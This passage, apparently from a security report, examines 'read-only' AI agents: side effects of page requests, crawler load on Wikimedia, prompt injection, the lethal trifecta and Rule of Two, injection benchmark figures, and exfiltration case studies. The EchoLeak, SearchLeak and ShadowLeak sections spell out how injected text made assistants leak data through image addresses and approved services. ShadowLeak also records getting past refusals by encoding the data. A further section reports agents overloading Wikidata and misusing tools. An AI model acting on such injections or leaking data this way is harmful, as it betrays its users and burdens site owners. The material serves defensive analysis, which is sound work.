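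Products differ in which operations they treat as read-only. *Takedown* reports that four of the eight agents it covers had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and that only A4 used it without the user's approval. A1 always asked before fetching a page, but it let the makers of add-ons decide whether their tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that supplied tools to A1, seven did not ask for approval, including a web search extension from Microsoft. A1's users could therefore be asked to approve fetching a web page but not searching the web.

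A2, A4 and A7 also read files outside the project folder without asking. Of these, only A4 also fetched web pages without asking. An attacker who got instructions into A4's context could have it open a private file anywhere on the computer and request a page from the attacker's server with the file's contents in the address, all without the user seeing an approval prompt.

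## Does reading the web leave it unchanged?

Some products fetch web pages without asking the user because they class a page request as a read. The agent only receives text and changes nothing itself, but someone else's computer has to do some work to supply the page.

### What happens when an agent requests a page

When Ines's assistant fetches the letting agent's page, its software sends the site's server a request containing the page's address, a method (a word for the kind of request) and usually the software's name. The server also receives the network address the request came from, and it normally logs the request. It may then send a stored copy of the page, or it may run a program that looks up current rents in a database, counts the visit, picks an advertisement and assembles a page for this visitor. Whoever runs the site decides what that program does, and neither Ines nor the assistant's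 developer can inspect it.

Browsers and web servers communicate using a protocol called HTTP. Its standard, RFC 9110, calls a request method "safe" if its meaning is "essentially read-only". A client that uses a safe method "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, but POST, which submits data such as forms and orders, is not.

The definition covers only what the client asks for. The standard explicitly allows a server to respond to a safe request with side effects, even harmful ones. Its examples include a log that grows until the disk is full and the server fails, and a click on an advertisement, which often charges the advertiser's account. The standard sensibly doesn't hold the client accountable for effects it didn't request, but that doesn't help Ines predict what a request will do.

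The method can also make a read look like a write. RFC 9110 suggests that sites use POST for some searches to keep sensitive terms out of the address. An agent restricted to GET could not run such a search, even though the search changes nothing.

### The program that clicked every link

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind a page's links before the user clicked them. Within two days, the software company 37signals was blocking it. The company's blog post *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005) explained that customers had reported their pages "disappearing" from Backpack, its new information manager. Backpack used ordinary links for deleting things, and the accelerator was requesting those links along with all the others.

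Backpack's confirmation boxes didn't stop the accelerator. The browser runs the code for an "are you sure?" box when a person clicks a link, but the accelerator requested the link's address without running that code. Requiring a login didn't stop it either, because the accelerator ran on the user's own computer and sent its requests under the user's login.

Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that some 37signals customers had lost whole accounts. He also spoke to a programmer who could no longer use his webmail, apparently because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, told Hicks that the accelerator tried to avoid such accidents by skipping addresses containing a question mark, since links that perform actions such as deletion typically have one. The rule evidently missed 37signals' links.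 Like some of the coding agents' lists of safe commands, it failed because it relied on how an operation is written to determine what it does.

People disagreed about who was at fault. Jason Fried, 37signals' president, admitted that deletion should technically have been behind a button, which would send a POST. But the HTTP standard of the time said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data, and Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that "SHOULD NOT" has a defined meaning in such documents, which is weaker than a prohibition. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued in the comments on his company's post that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception, because until then only people had got past it.

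Under RFC 9110, if an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the site's owner "MUST disable or disallow" that action for safe methods. The owner is therefore responsible for fixing the site, but the deleted pages belong to the user, who can't check whether the owner has complied.

An AI agent is less likely than the accelerator to cause this particular accident. It requests only the pages that seem relevant to its task, and the model will usually recognise that a link labelled "delete" is not a source of information. A simple fetch tool also has no access to the user's logged-in sessions, so websites treat it as a logged-out visitor. An agent that operates the user's own browser has the same access the accelerator had, though it is better at judging which links to follow.

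### Links that act when someone opens them

Some links work without a login because the address contains a secret code that identifies the user. Companies send such links by email, and Ines's assistant can read her email. It follows from RFC 9110's account of side effects that opening such a link could change something, and so could sending a request to a service that charges by use. The examples below are possibilities, not reported accidents.

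| What the agent opens | What the request may do | Can Ines reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribe link | Take her off a supplier's mailing list | Yes, once she notices the emails have stopped |
| Confirmation link | Confirm a booking, an order or a change of terms | Sometimes |
| One-time login link | Use up the link before she clicks it | Yes, by asking for another |
| Message with a read receipt or tracking image | Show the sender that someone opened it, and when | No |
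| Page on a metered service | Add a charge or use up an allowance | Rarely |

The confirmation link is the most worrying of these. Suppose the landlord's email contains a link to accept the new rent, and the landlord's software records acceptance as soon as anyone opens it. The assistant opens the link to find out the new terms and, by doing so, accepts them. A site that follows the standard would instead show a page with an "accept" button and record acceptance only when Ines pressed it.

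Read receipts are much less serious, but they are harder to prevent by following the standard, since a server may log any request. If the assistant's software loads the images in the landlord's email, he may learn that someone opened it on Sunday night, which Ines may have preferred to keep private.

### Search queries that become web pages

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had left traces on the public web while being tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Some shops and other commercial sites automatically create a page for whatever a visitor searches for, put the search terms in its address, and leave it up for search engines to index. Over many test runs, the agents' searches left fragments of their work, such as guesses and ways of breaking a question into parts, in the addresses of these pages. Later agents came across the pages,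 and one correctly worked out that several AI agents had already run searches for the same puzzle.

On a site like this, an agent publishes its query whenever it searches, even though the search tool could accurately be labeled read-only. The site puts the query at a public address where strangers can find it. The main difference from posting a comment is that neither the agent's user nor its developer meant to publish anything.

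This is harmless for most queries, such as a search by Ines's assistant for a brass door handle, but a query that mentions her dispute with the landlord would expose something private. Less obviously, a later agent may mistake the page for evidence. If one agent guesses that a clue refers to a certain person and searches for the two together, the resulting page contains both, and another agent could take it as a sign that somebody had independently made the connection.

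The BrowseComp pages contained search terms, not the answers themselves, and it is unclear whether they helped or misled the agents that found them. But they are a growing problem for people who run such tests because, unlike a leaked answer sheet, they accumulate with every run. They probably also cluster around the same phrases, since agents given the same question tend to search for similar things. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses wasn't enough, which is unsurprising if each new query can create a new address.

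### The cost of being read

Every request also uses some of the server's time. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, says that a client using a safe method won't create unnecessary load. RFC 9110 says only that "reasonable use" of a safe method is not expected to cause an "unusual burden". Those qualifiers matter a great deal for automated readers.

The best measurements come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of the Foundation's slides from 2025, put the growth in bandwidth since January 2024 at 50% and attributed most of it to bots. (Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* has the same figure for multimedia downloads only.) Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot's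 page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive:

(0.65 / 0.35) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

This is only a rough figure, because the 65% covers every way of accessing Wikimedia's systems and the 35% covers page views alone. The gap arises because people mostly read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near its readers. Bots also open obscure pages, and those requests have to go to a main data centre. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan that pages loaded slowly for some users. According to Engadget, Wikimedia could normally have handled such a spike.

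Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reports that LWN.net, a Linux news site, compared AI scraper traffic to a denial-of-service attack and said it slowed the site for everyone.

Most of this traffic comes from training crawlers, which copy as many pages as they can to train future models. Ines's assistant opens a few pages to answer one question, so it would be wrong to blame assistants like hers for Wikimedia's bandwidth use. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* separates the two, using the term "user action" for bots that fetch pages for a task a user has directed. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and also sells tools for controlling bots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

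In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare sorted by purpose were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Mixed-purpose crawlers made more than 36% of the requests. Search and user action together made up 11.92% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.14% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare reported that user action alone grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

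AI traffic for user action grew from a very low base. In 2025, Google's crawler made 4.5% of the requests for web pages that Cloudflare handled, and all other AI bots made 4.2%. If those shares still held and 11.92% of this combined traffic were for search or user action, those two purposes would account for about 1% of page requests. The share for user action alone could be lower, because this estimate includes search indexing. It could also be higher, because AI traffic has grown since then and an agent that operates an ordinary browser may be counted as a person.

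Agents can still overload a service when many of them use it heavily. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 2026) describes traffic that the Foundation believes came from agents operated by OpenAI. The traffic included millions of automated requests, crawls of millions of pages, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's fact database. The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report.

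In an engineering ticket about a 2026 incident on the query service, probably the same one, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) notes that time-outs returned to their usual rate once staff blocked the scrapers. This is good evidence that automated reading caused the time-outs, but not that OpenAI's agents did most of that reading. These agents also weren't read-only, since they made test edits and some tried to misuse a citation tool and a public notepad. But the load came from queries and page requests, which a read-only agent could also send.

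Heavy reading can delay other people's edits. Wikimedia tells the bots that edit Wikidata to slow down when the Wikidata Query Service's data falls more than ten minutes behind (Wikimedia Foundation, *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10*, 2025). An agent with no write access could delay thousands of edits if its queries put the service that far behind. Removing an agent's write tools stops it from making a system unavailable by deleting data, but not by sending too many requests.

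Crawlers also inconvenience ordinary readers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that the Foundation blocks or slows about 25% of all automated requests. Some crawler operators get around limits by routing requests through home internet connections, which makes the requests hard to tell from those of people. The Foundation thinks this is the most likely reason that so many websites now ask visitors to prove they are human.

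### Which side effects matter?

Almost every page request adds a log entry, raises a visit count and uses a moment of computing, but these effects are trivial for a single question. Load becomes a problem only in aggregate, and it affects site owners rather than the people using the agents. If a million people each had an assistant that made 20 requests a day, the total would average about 230 requests a second. That is negligible when spread across the web, but a small site or a database that does a lot of work for each query could not cope if it were all directed there. A commenter on 37signals' post similarly noted in 2005 that prefetching multiplied each user's load even on sites that followed the standard perfectly.

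Serious harm to the user is probably rare because it requires both a badly built link and a request that carries the user's authority, either through a logged-in session or through a code in the address. The developer of Ines's assistant can keep the fetch tool out of her logged-in sessions and make the software ask her before it opens a link from her email. Without access to those sessions, the assistant couldn't read pages behind a login, which is a real loss if her bank statements or supplier accounts are there. Asking about email links would require only an occasional click from her, and it would have given her a chance to stop the assistant from accepting the new rent.

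Developers can reduce the load on websites by limiting how fast an agent sends requests, keeping copies of pages it has already fetched, and identifying the agent honestly. Identifying the agent can also let it read more, because Wikimedia allows more requests from bots that identify themselves more strongly.

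## How can text that an agent reads make it act?

The letting agent's page that Ines's assistant opens may include a sentence addressed to AI assistants. In most agents, only the model's training determines whether it treats that sentence as information about the page or as an instruction to carry out.

### One context, no enforced boundary

A language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The developer's instructions, Ines's question, the landlord's letter and the stranger's page all become part of that sequence. The software adds markers to show where each piece begins and what kind it is, and developers train models to give more weight to the user than to a web page. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) concludes that models can't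 reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent, and one would be hard to add because people want models to follow instructions in ordinary language. Ines may even want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, for example when she asks it how to fill in a form.

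*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of the problem. It showed that an attacker with no access to the victim's system could leave instructions where a model would later retrieve them, such as on a web page or in an email. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In the paper's tests, Microsoft's Bing Chat followed instructions in web page text that the user couldn't see. The paper also described a staged attack, in which a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

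Early attacks were mostly blunt orders, which newer models are better at ignoring. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible lies. One example from 2025 was an email that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring. It presented collecting an employee's details as part of the job and claimed that the assistant already had permission to submit them. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI says that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss such attacks because they are as hard to recognise as a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

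Hostile text can also arrive with the agent's own tools. The software puts each tool's description in the model's context so that the model knows how to call the tool. A malicious supplier can write instructions into that description, which places them in the context before the agent opens any page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that the security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection or this kind of "tool poisoning" in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

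### Borrowed authority

An injection is valuable to an attacker mainly because the AI agent has permissions that the attacker lacks. For example, Ines's assistant can search her mailbox, which the letting agent can't do.

Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) that had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

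Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using. He considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but the folder held other sensitive files and people would keep adding more. Lists of suspicious phrases used to screen what agents read have much the same weakness. He preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user who wanted output written to a file would have to supply a capability for it, and nobody could supply one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

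Ines's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. If text hidden in the letting agent's page makes the model search her mail for "payroll", the mail provider receives a valid credential and a permitted request, and cannot tell that a stranger's text prompted the search. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions are authorised.

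The analogy to Hardy's compiler is imperfect. The compiler always did what its code specified, so a programmer could in principle work out every file it might write to. A model's response to new text is much harder to predict, and the person who wrote the text may not be a user of the system.

### What an injected read-only agent can still do

Even without write tools, the assistant can do three things for an attacker.

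First, it can read more than Ines asked it to. Answering her question required only one letter and one lease, but the credential covers the whole mailbox, so an injected instruction can make the model search through payroll, medical correspondence or password resets. This puts private material in the same context as the attacker's instructions, though it does no harm by itself.

The text an agent reads can also determine where the agent sends requests. Because the model writes the address, an instruction to fetch a page can make the agent send a message in that address.

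Finally, the agent can change its answer. Greshake and colleagues found that a prompt-injected model might summarise search results wrongly, show only some of its sources, or run further searches for evidence that supported the attacker's claim. The further searches are a particular problem for users who check whether an answer has citations, because the model may have found sources that support the attacker's claim.

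### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a test for whether an attacker can use an injection to steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to take, no way to give instructions or no way to receive the data.

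Meta's security team built on this in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It also borrowed from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. As Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains, code there may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version lets an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

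- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't start again with a fresh context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. It needs human approval or some other reliable check.

Property C covers both changing state and communicating externally, and removing write tools takes away only the first. If a "read-only" agent can still request pages, a developer who crosses off C has misapplied the rule. Ines's assistant has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties, even though it cannot change any files. She can remove any one of them, but she would have to give something up each time.

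| Property | Where the assistant has it | How to remove it | What Ines loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Web pages, and emails from people she doesn't know | Stop web access and admit only messages from senders she trusts | Local rents |
| B | Her mailbox and documents | Research the web in a session with no access to them | The comparison with her lease |
| C | Page requests whose addresses the model writes | Open only addresses that a trusted service returned | Pages that the service didn't list |

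The third row comes from Meta's example of a travel assistant, which is not allowed to visit addresses it constructs itself. This is probably the best choice for Ines, because her agent can still use both the lease and most of the web. But the search query still goes to the search service, so she has to trust that service with whatever the model puts in the query.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration once during a session. The assistant could research local rents first, with no access to Ines's files, and the software would then disable all outside communication before opening the lease. If a web page contained hidden instructions, they would still be in the context when the assistant opened the lease, but the model would have no way of sending the lease anywhere. The assistant in the earlier example used the wrong order, since it opened the letter and the lease before it went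 to the web. The drawback of going to the web first is that the assistant can't use details from the lease, such as the size of the shop, to find comparable rents.

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to the label, because an agent that takes in untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk".

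Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection to the rule, but it leaves the developer to decide which systems matter, and it considers only harm to the user. A prompt-injected research agent that requested a small website's pages thousands of times would have properties A and C but not B. The requests would not harm the agent's user, but they could harm the website's owner.

### How often do injections succeed?

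Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a benchmark that the company built with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The testers selected 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models and estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts.

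| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model not made by Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic chose what to publish, but the setup didn't obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the rival services may have had some.

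Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who could refine their attacks on the test scenarios. These are the results with extended thinking, in which the model produces reasoning before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | The same with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
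| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In the browser test, the safeguards were auto mode's classifier and its scan of incoming material. The other two tests used only the scan. The browser result led The Decoder to publish *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it is statistically compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being vulnerable, and a real attacker will look for scenarios unlike those tested. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

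Attack success rates in one test are a poor guide to rates in another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts, nearly as low a rate as for Opus 5, but 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against it without safeguards. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded about six times as often as single attempts did on the Gray Swan benchmark. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but VentureBeat reports that on tasks involving a screen, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

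The Gray Swan benchmark overstates some risks of a read-only agent and omits others. It counts attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking data, destroying data or making payments. An agent without write tools can't do most of these directly, so many of the attacks would fail regardless of the model. But the benchmark's list of harms doesn't include misleading answers, which an attack can cause a read-only agent to give.

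### What repeated attempts add

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 unrelated attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is why Willison regards even a 95% detection rate as a failing grade in security.

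Real attempts are not independent. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, it would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

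The browser results for Opus 5 show the same thing more starkly. Attacks succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48 times. All of those successes came in 11 scenarios, where the attacks worked about 43% of the time. The 3.70% is an average across pages, most of which were harmless to this model and a few of which were very dangerous. Ines can't tell which kind her assistant is about to open.

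Anthropic argues that these tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target's system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is reasonable for an attack on Ines alone, but an attacker can also put one injection on a public page and wait for a million agents to read it. At an average success rate of 0.2%, it would work on 2,000 of them. Because successes cluster, a particular injection is more likely to work on far more agents than that, or on almost none, than on about 2,000.

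Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Willison's post on the Rule of Two also covers *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence, most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate against PromptGuard, a filter for injected text, rose from 26% with fixed attacks to 94% with automated adaptive ones.

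Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. Against new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their weakness, the copy trained on the larger collection fell for up to 47.5% and the other for up to 27.5%. The researchers attribute this to the larger collection consisting mostly of the same few tricks in new wording.

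Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With this training, ordinary attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. PromptGuard, a filter tested in the same experiments, did slightly better against one attack, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the filter discarded whole documents. If PromptGuard discarded the landlord's letter as suspicious, the letter couldn't harm Ines, but she wouldn't get an answer either.

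### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and to use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do as a result. The software labels each piece of data with its source and whether it is private, keeps the labels attached as the agent combines data, and checks them before every tool call. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. An early form, Biba's low-water mark, lowers a program's trust level after it reads something unreliable.

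In Ines's case, a planning model could receive only her question and write a fixed list of steps: find the letter, find the lease, look up local rents, compare them. A second model, with no tools, would read the letting agent's page and return a single figure for the rent. The software would label that figure as coming from an untrusted site and the lease as private, and would block any web request whose address contained text from the lease. Hidden instructions to search for "payroll" would have no effect, because the second model can't call tools and the planning model never receives the page.

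CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to build agents along these lines. Willison, in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, describes "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before CaMeL appeared. Like a read-only database account, such a design still limits what the agent can do when the model behaves badly.

OpenAI uses a narrower check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, that looks for cases where the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. The check also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. A product that treated these as harmless reads would let them through. The check limits only one kind of action, but it lets the agent plan its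 work freely.

The stricter design is less flexible because agents often need to decide their next step from what they have just read. If the landlord's letter referred Ines to a web page with the full terms, an assistant with a fixed plan couldn't open the page without asking her. Labels also tend to spread when data is combined. Once the assistant has combined the lease with the letting agent's figure, the result is both private and untrusted, and a strict policy would let the assistant do very little with it except show it to Ines.

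The policy only has to allow the assistant to show Ines the rent figure, but the remaining attack works through that permission. Suppose the letting agent's page contains hidden text that makes the second model report a rent £400 above the true average. The figure arrives with the correct label, the plan continues as written, and no private data leaves. The assistant then tells Ines that her landlord's increase is modest. The rules about data flows have not failed, because they allow Ines to see the figure she requested from the web.

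Meta excludes this case from the Rule of Two, listing misinformation in the agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That ranking makes sense for an agent that can also pay bills, but if an assistant only gives answers, a wrong answer may be the worst thing an attacker can cause. The labels can still help if the software shows them to Ines, because she would see that the comparison depends on one page from a business that earns more when rents rise.

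## How does private data leave an agent that can only read?

Suppose the attacker who hid the text on the letting agent's page wants a six-digit security code that Ines's bank has just emailed her. The assistant can find the code but has no tool for sending it to anyone. The attacker therefore needs an outbound channel, which is any way the assistant's behaviour can carry information to an outsider. Most assistants have several, usually because they fetch or display content.

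### Five ways out

The simplest channel is the address of a web page. If the model adds the code to the end of an address on the attacker's site and fetches the page, the attacker can read the code in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that such a request can happen in the background, where the user may never notice it. Sometimes data can leak without the agent reaching the page. Software has to look up a site's name before contacting it, and the name itself can contain data, so Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, counts anything that triggers such a lookup as a possible leak.

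An image can leak data even if the agent has no tool for fetching pages. Chat programs commonly format the model's output using Markdown, a notation in which a short piece of text stands for an image at a given address. The model only has to write the address, and Ines's browser requests the image automatically when it displays the answer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, says that its author reported this flaw in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in early 2023. Microsoft blocked most images in Bing Chat that May, and OpenAI added its first protection in December.

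Link previews work in a similar way. Programs such as Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to show a summary of it under the message. If Ines talks to her assistant through one of them, a link in the assistant's reply can leak data before she clicks it. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can message, was exposed to this problem in Telegram by default. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages, as Willison (2024) notes, but an agent's developer has to know about a problem in someone else's program.

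A search query can also contain the code, but the attacker can see the query only if they run the search service or the site publishes what people search for, as some shops do.

The last channel is the answer itself. Ines might paste the assistant's comparison of rents into an email to the landlord without noticing that it mentions how much she can afford. An attacker can try to put such a detail into the answer, but it can also end up there without an attack. Controls on the agent's network access can't prevent this, because Ines is entitled to see the detail and she is the one who sends it.

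### EchoLeak: one email and no clicks

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure. Copilot could read the user's emails and files but could not send an email by itself, so the attack was a fair test of how well a ban on sending email protects private data.

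The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Microsoft had defences at most of the stages that follow.

| Stage | Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives containing instructions for Copilot | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The wording resembled an ordinary business request to a human reader |
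| Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | Nothing separated outside material from internal material | Both entered the same context |
| Copilot writes a link whose address contains private data | A filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed a second way of writing links in Markdown |
| An image replaces the link, so nobody has to click | A rule that the browser may load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received |

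The browser rule in the last row is a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser to list the places the page may load content from. Microsoft's list didn't include the attacker's site, but it did include the Teams service. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using a web address that contained the private data. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

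Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. That claim is doubtful because Embrace The Red's author had reported flaws in 2023, and because EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. EchoLeak is still good evidence that an assistant with no sending tool can send data, and that an attacker can get past several reasonable defences if each one has a gap.

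### SearchLeak: another approved service

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security vendor Varonis, described a similar leak from the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's real website with a search query already in the address. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so one click was enough to make it search the victim's mailbox. The victim didn't need to receive a hostile document. Because the link led to a Microsoft address, tools that check links for suspicious websites were unlikely to flag it.

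The instructions told Copilot to put the title of an email into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image codes in an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image.

As with EchoLeak, a content security policy should have stopped a request to the attacker's site, but the attack went through an approved service, this time Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies, so Bing's server requested the attacker's address, with the email's title in it. Companies often put security codes in email titles, and Varonis stole one in its demonstration.

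Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Removing Teams or Bing from the approved list would close one leak, but the list still fails if any other service on it will fetch an address for a stranger. Varonis advises security teams to check approved services for this behaviour. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw involving crafted addresses in August 2026.

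### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

In both Copilot attacks, the victim's browser made the first request, so the victim's employer had some chance of seeing or blocking it. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, another security vendor, describes an attack in which OpenAI's servers made the request. Radware tested ChatGPT's Deep Research with access to a Gmail account and the web. The user only had to ask for research on the day's emails. One of those emails contained hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address and open a web page with both in its URL. Because the agent's browsing tool runs in OpenAI's data centres, nothing unusual appeared on the user's screen or the employer's network.

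Radware needed several attempts to develop the attack. The agent rejected direct instructions to send personal data, and when given a suspicious address, it searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware made progress by naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to retry after failures. The agent still wouldn't put readable personal data into an address, so the final version told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. OpenAI's protections evidently made the attack harder, but they depended on the model or a filter recognising private data, which the encoding prevented.

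Radware reports a 100% success rate but doesn't say how many times it ran the final version. OpenAI later described what appears to be the same email and reported a 50% success rate. The two may have tested different versions, and either rate is high enough to matter. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and Radware (2025) announced it on 18 September.

### How often would a check on the answer catch a leak?

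Each of these cases shows that a leak was possible. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often leaks happen when there is little to prevent them. They ran an agent on their own machines and always asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's software put the page's contents into the context, which also held a secret such as an API key (a password that programs use to identify themselves). The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server.

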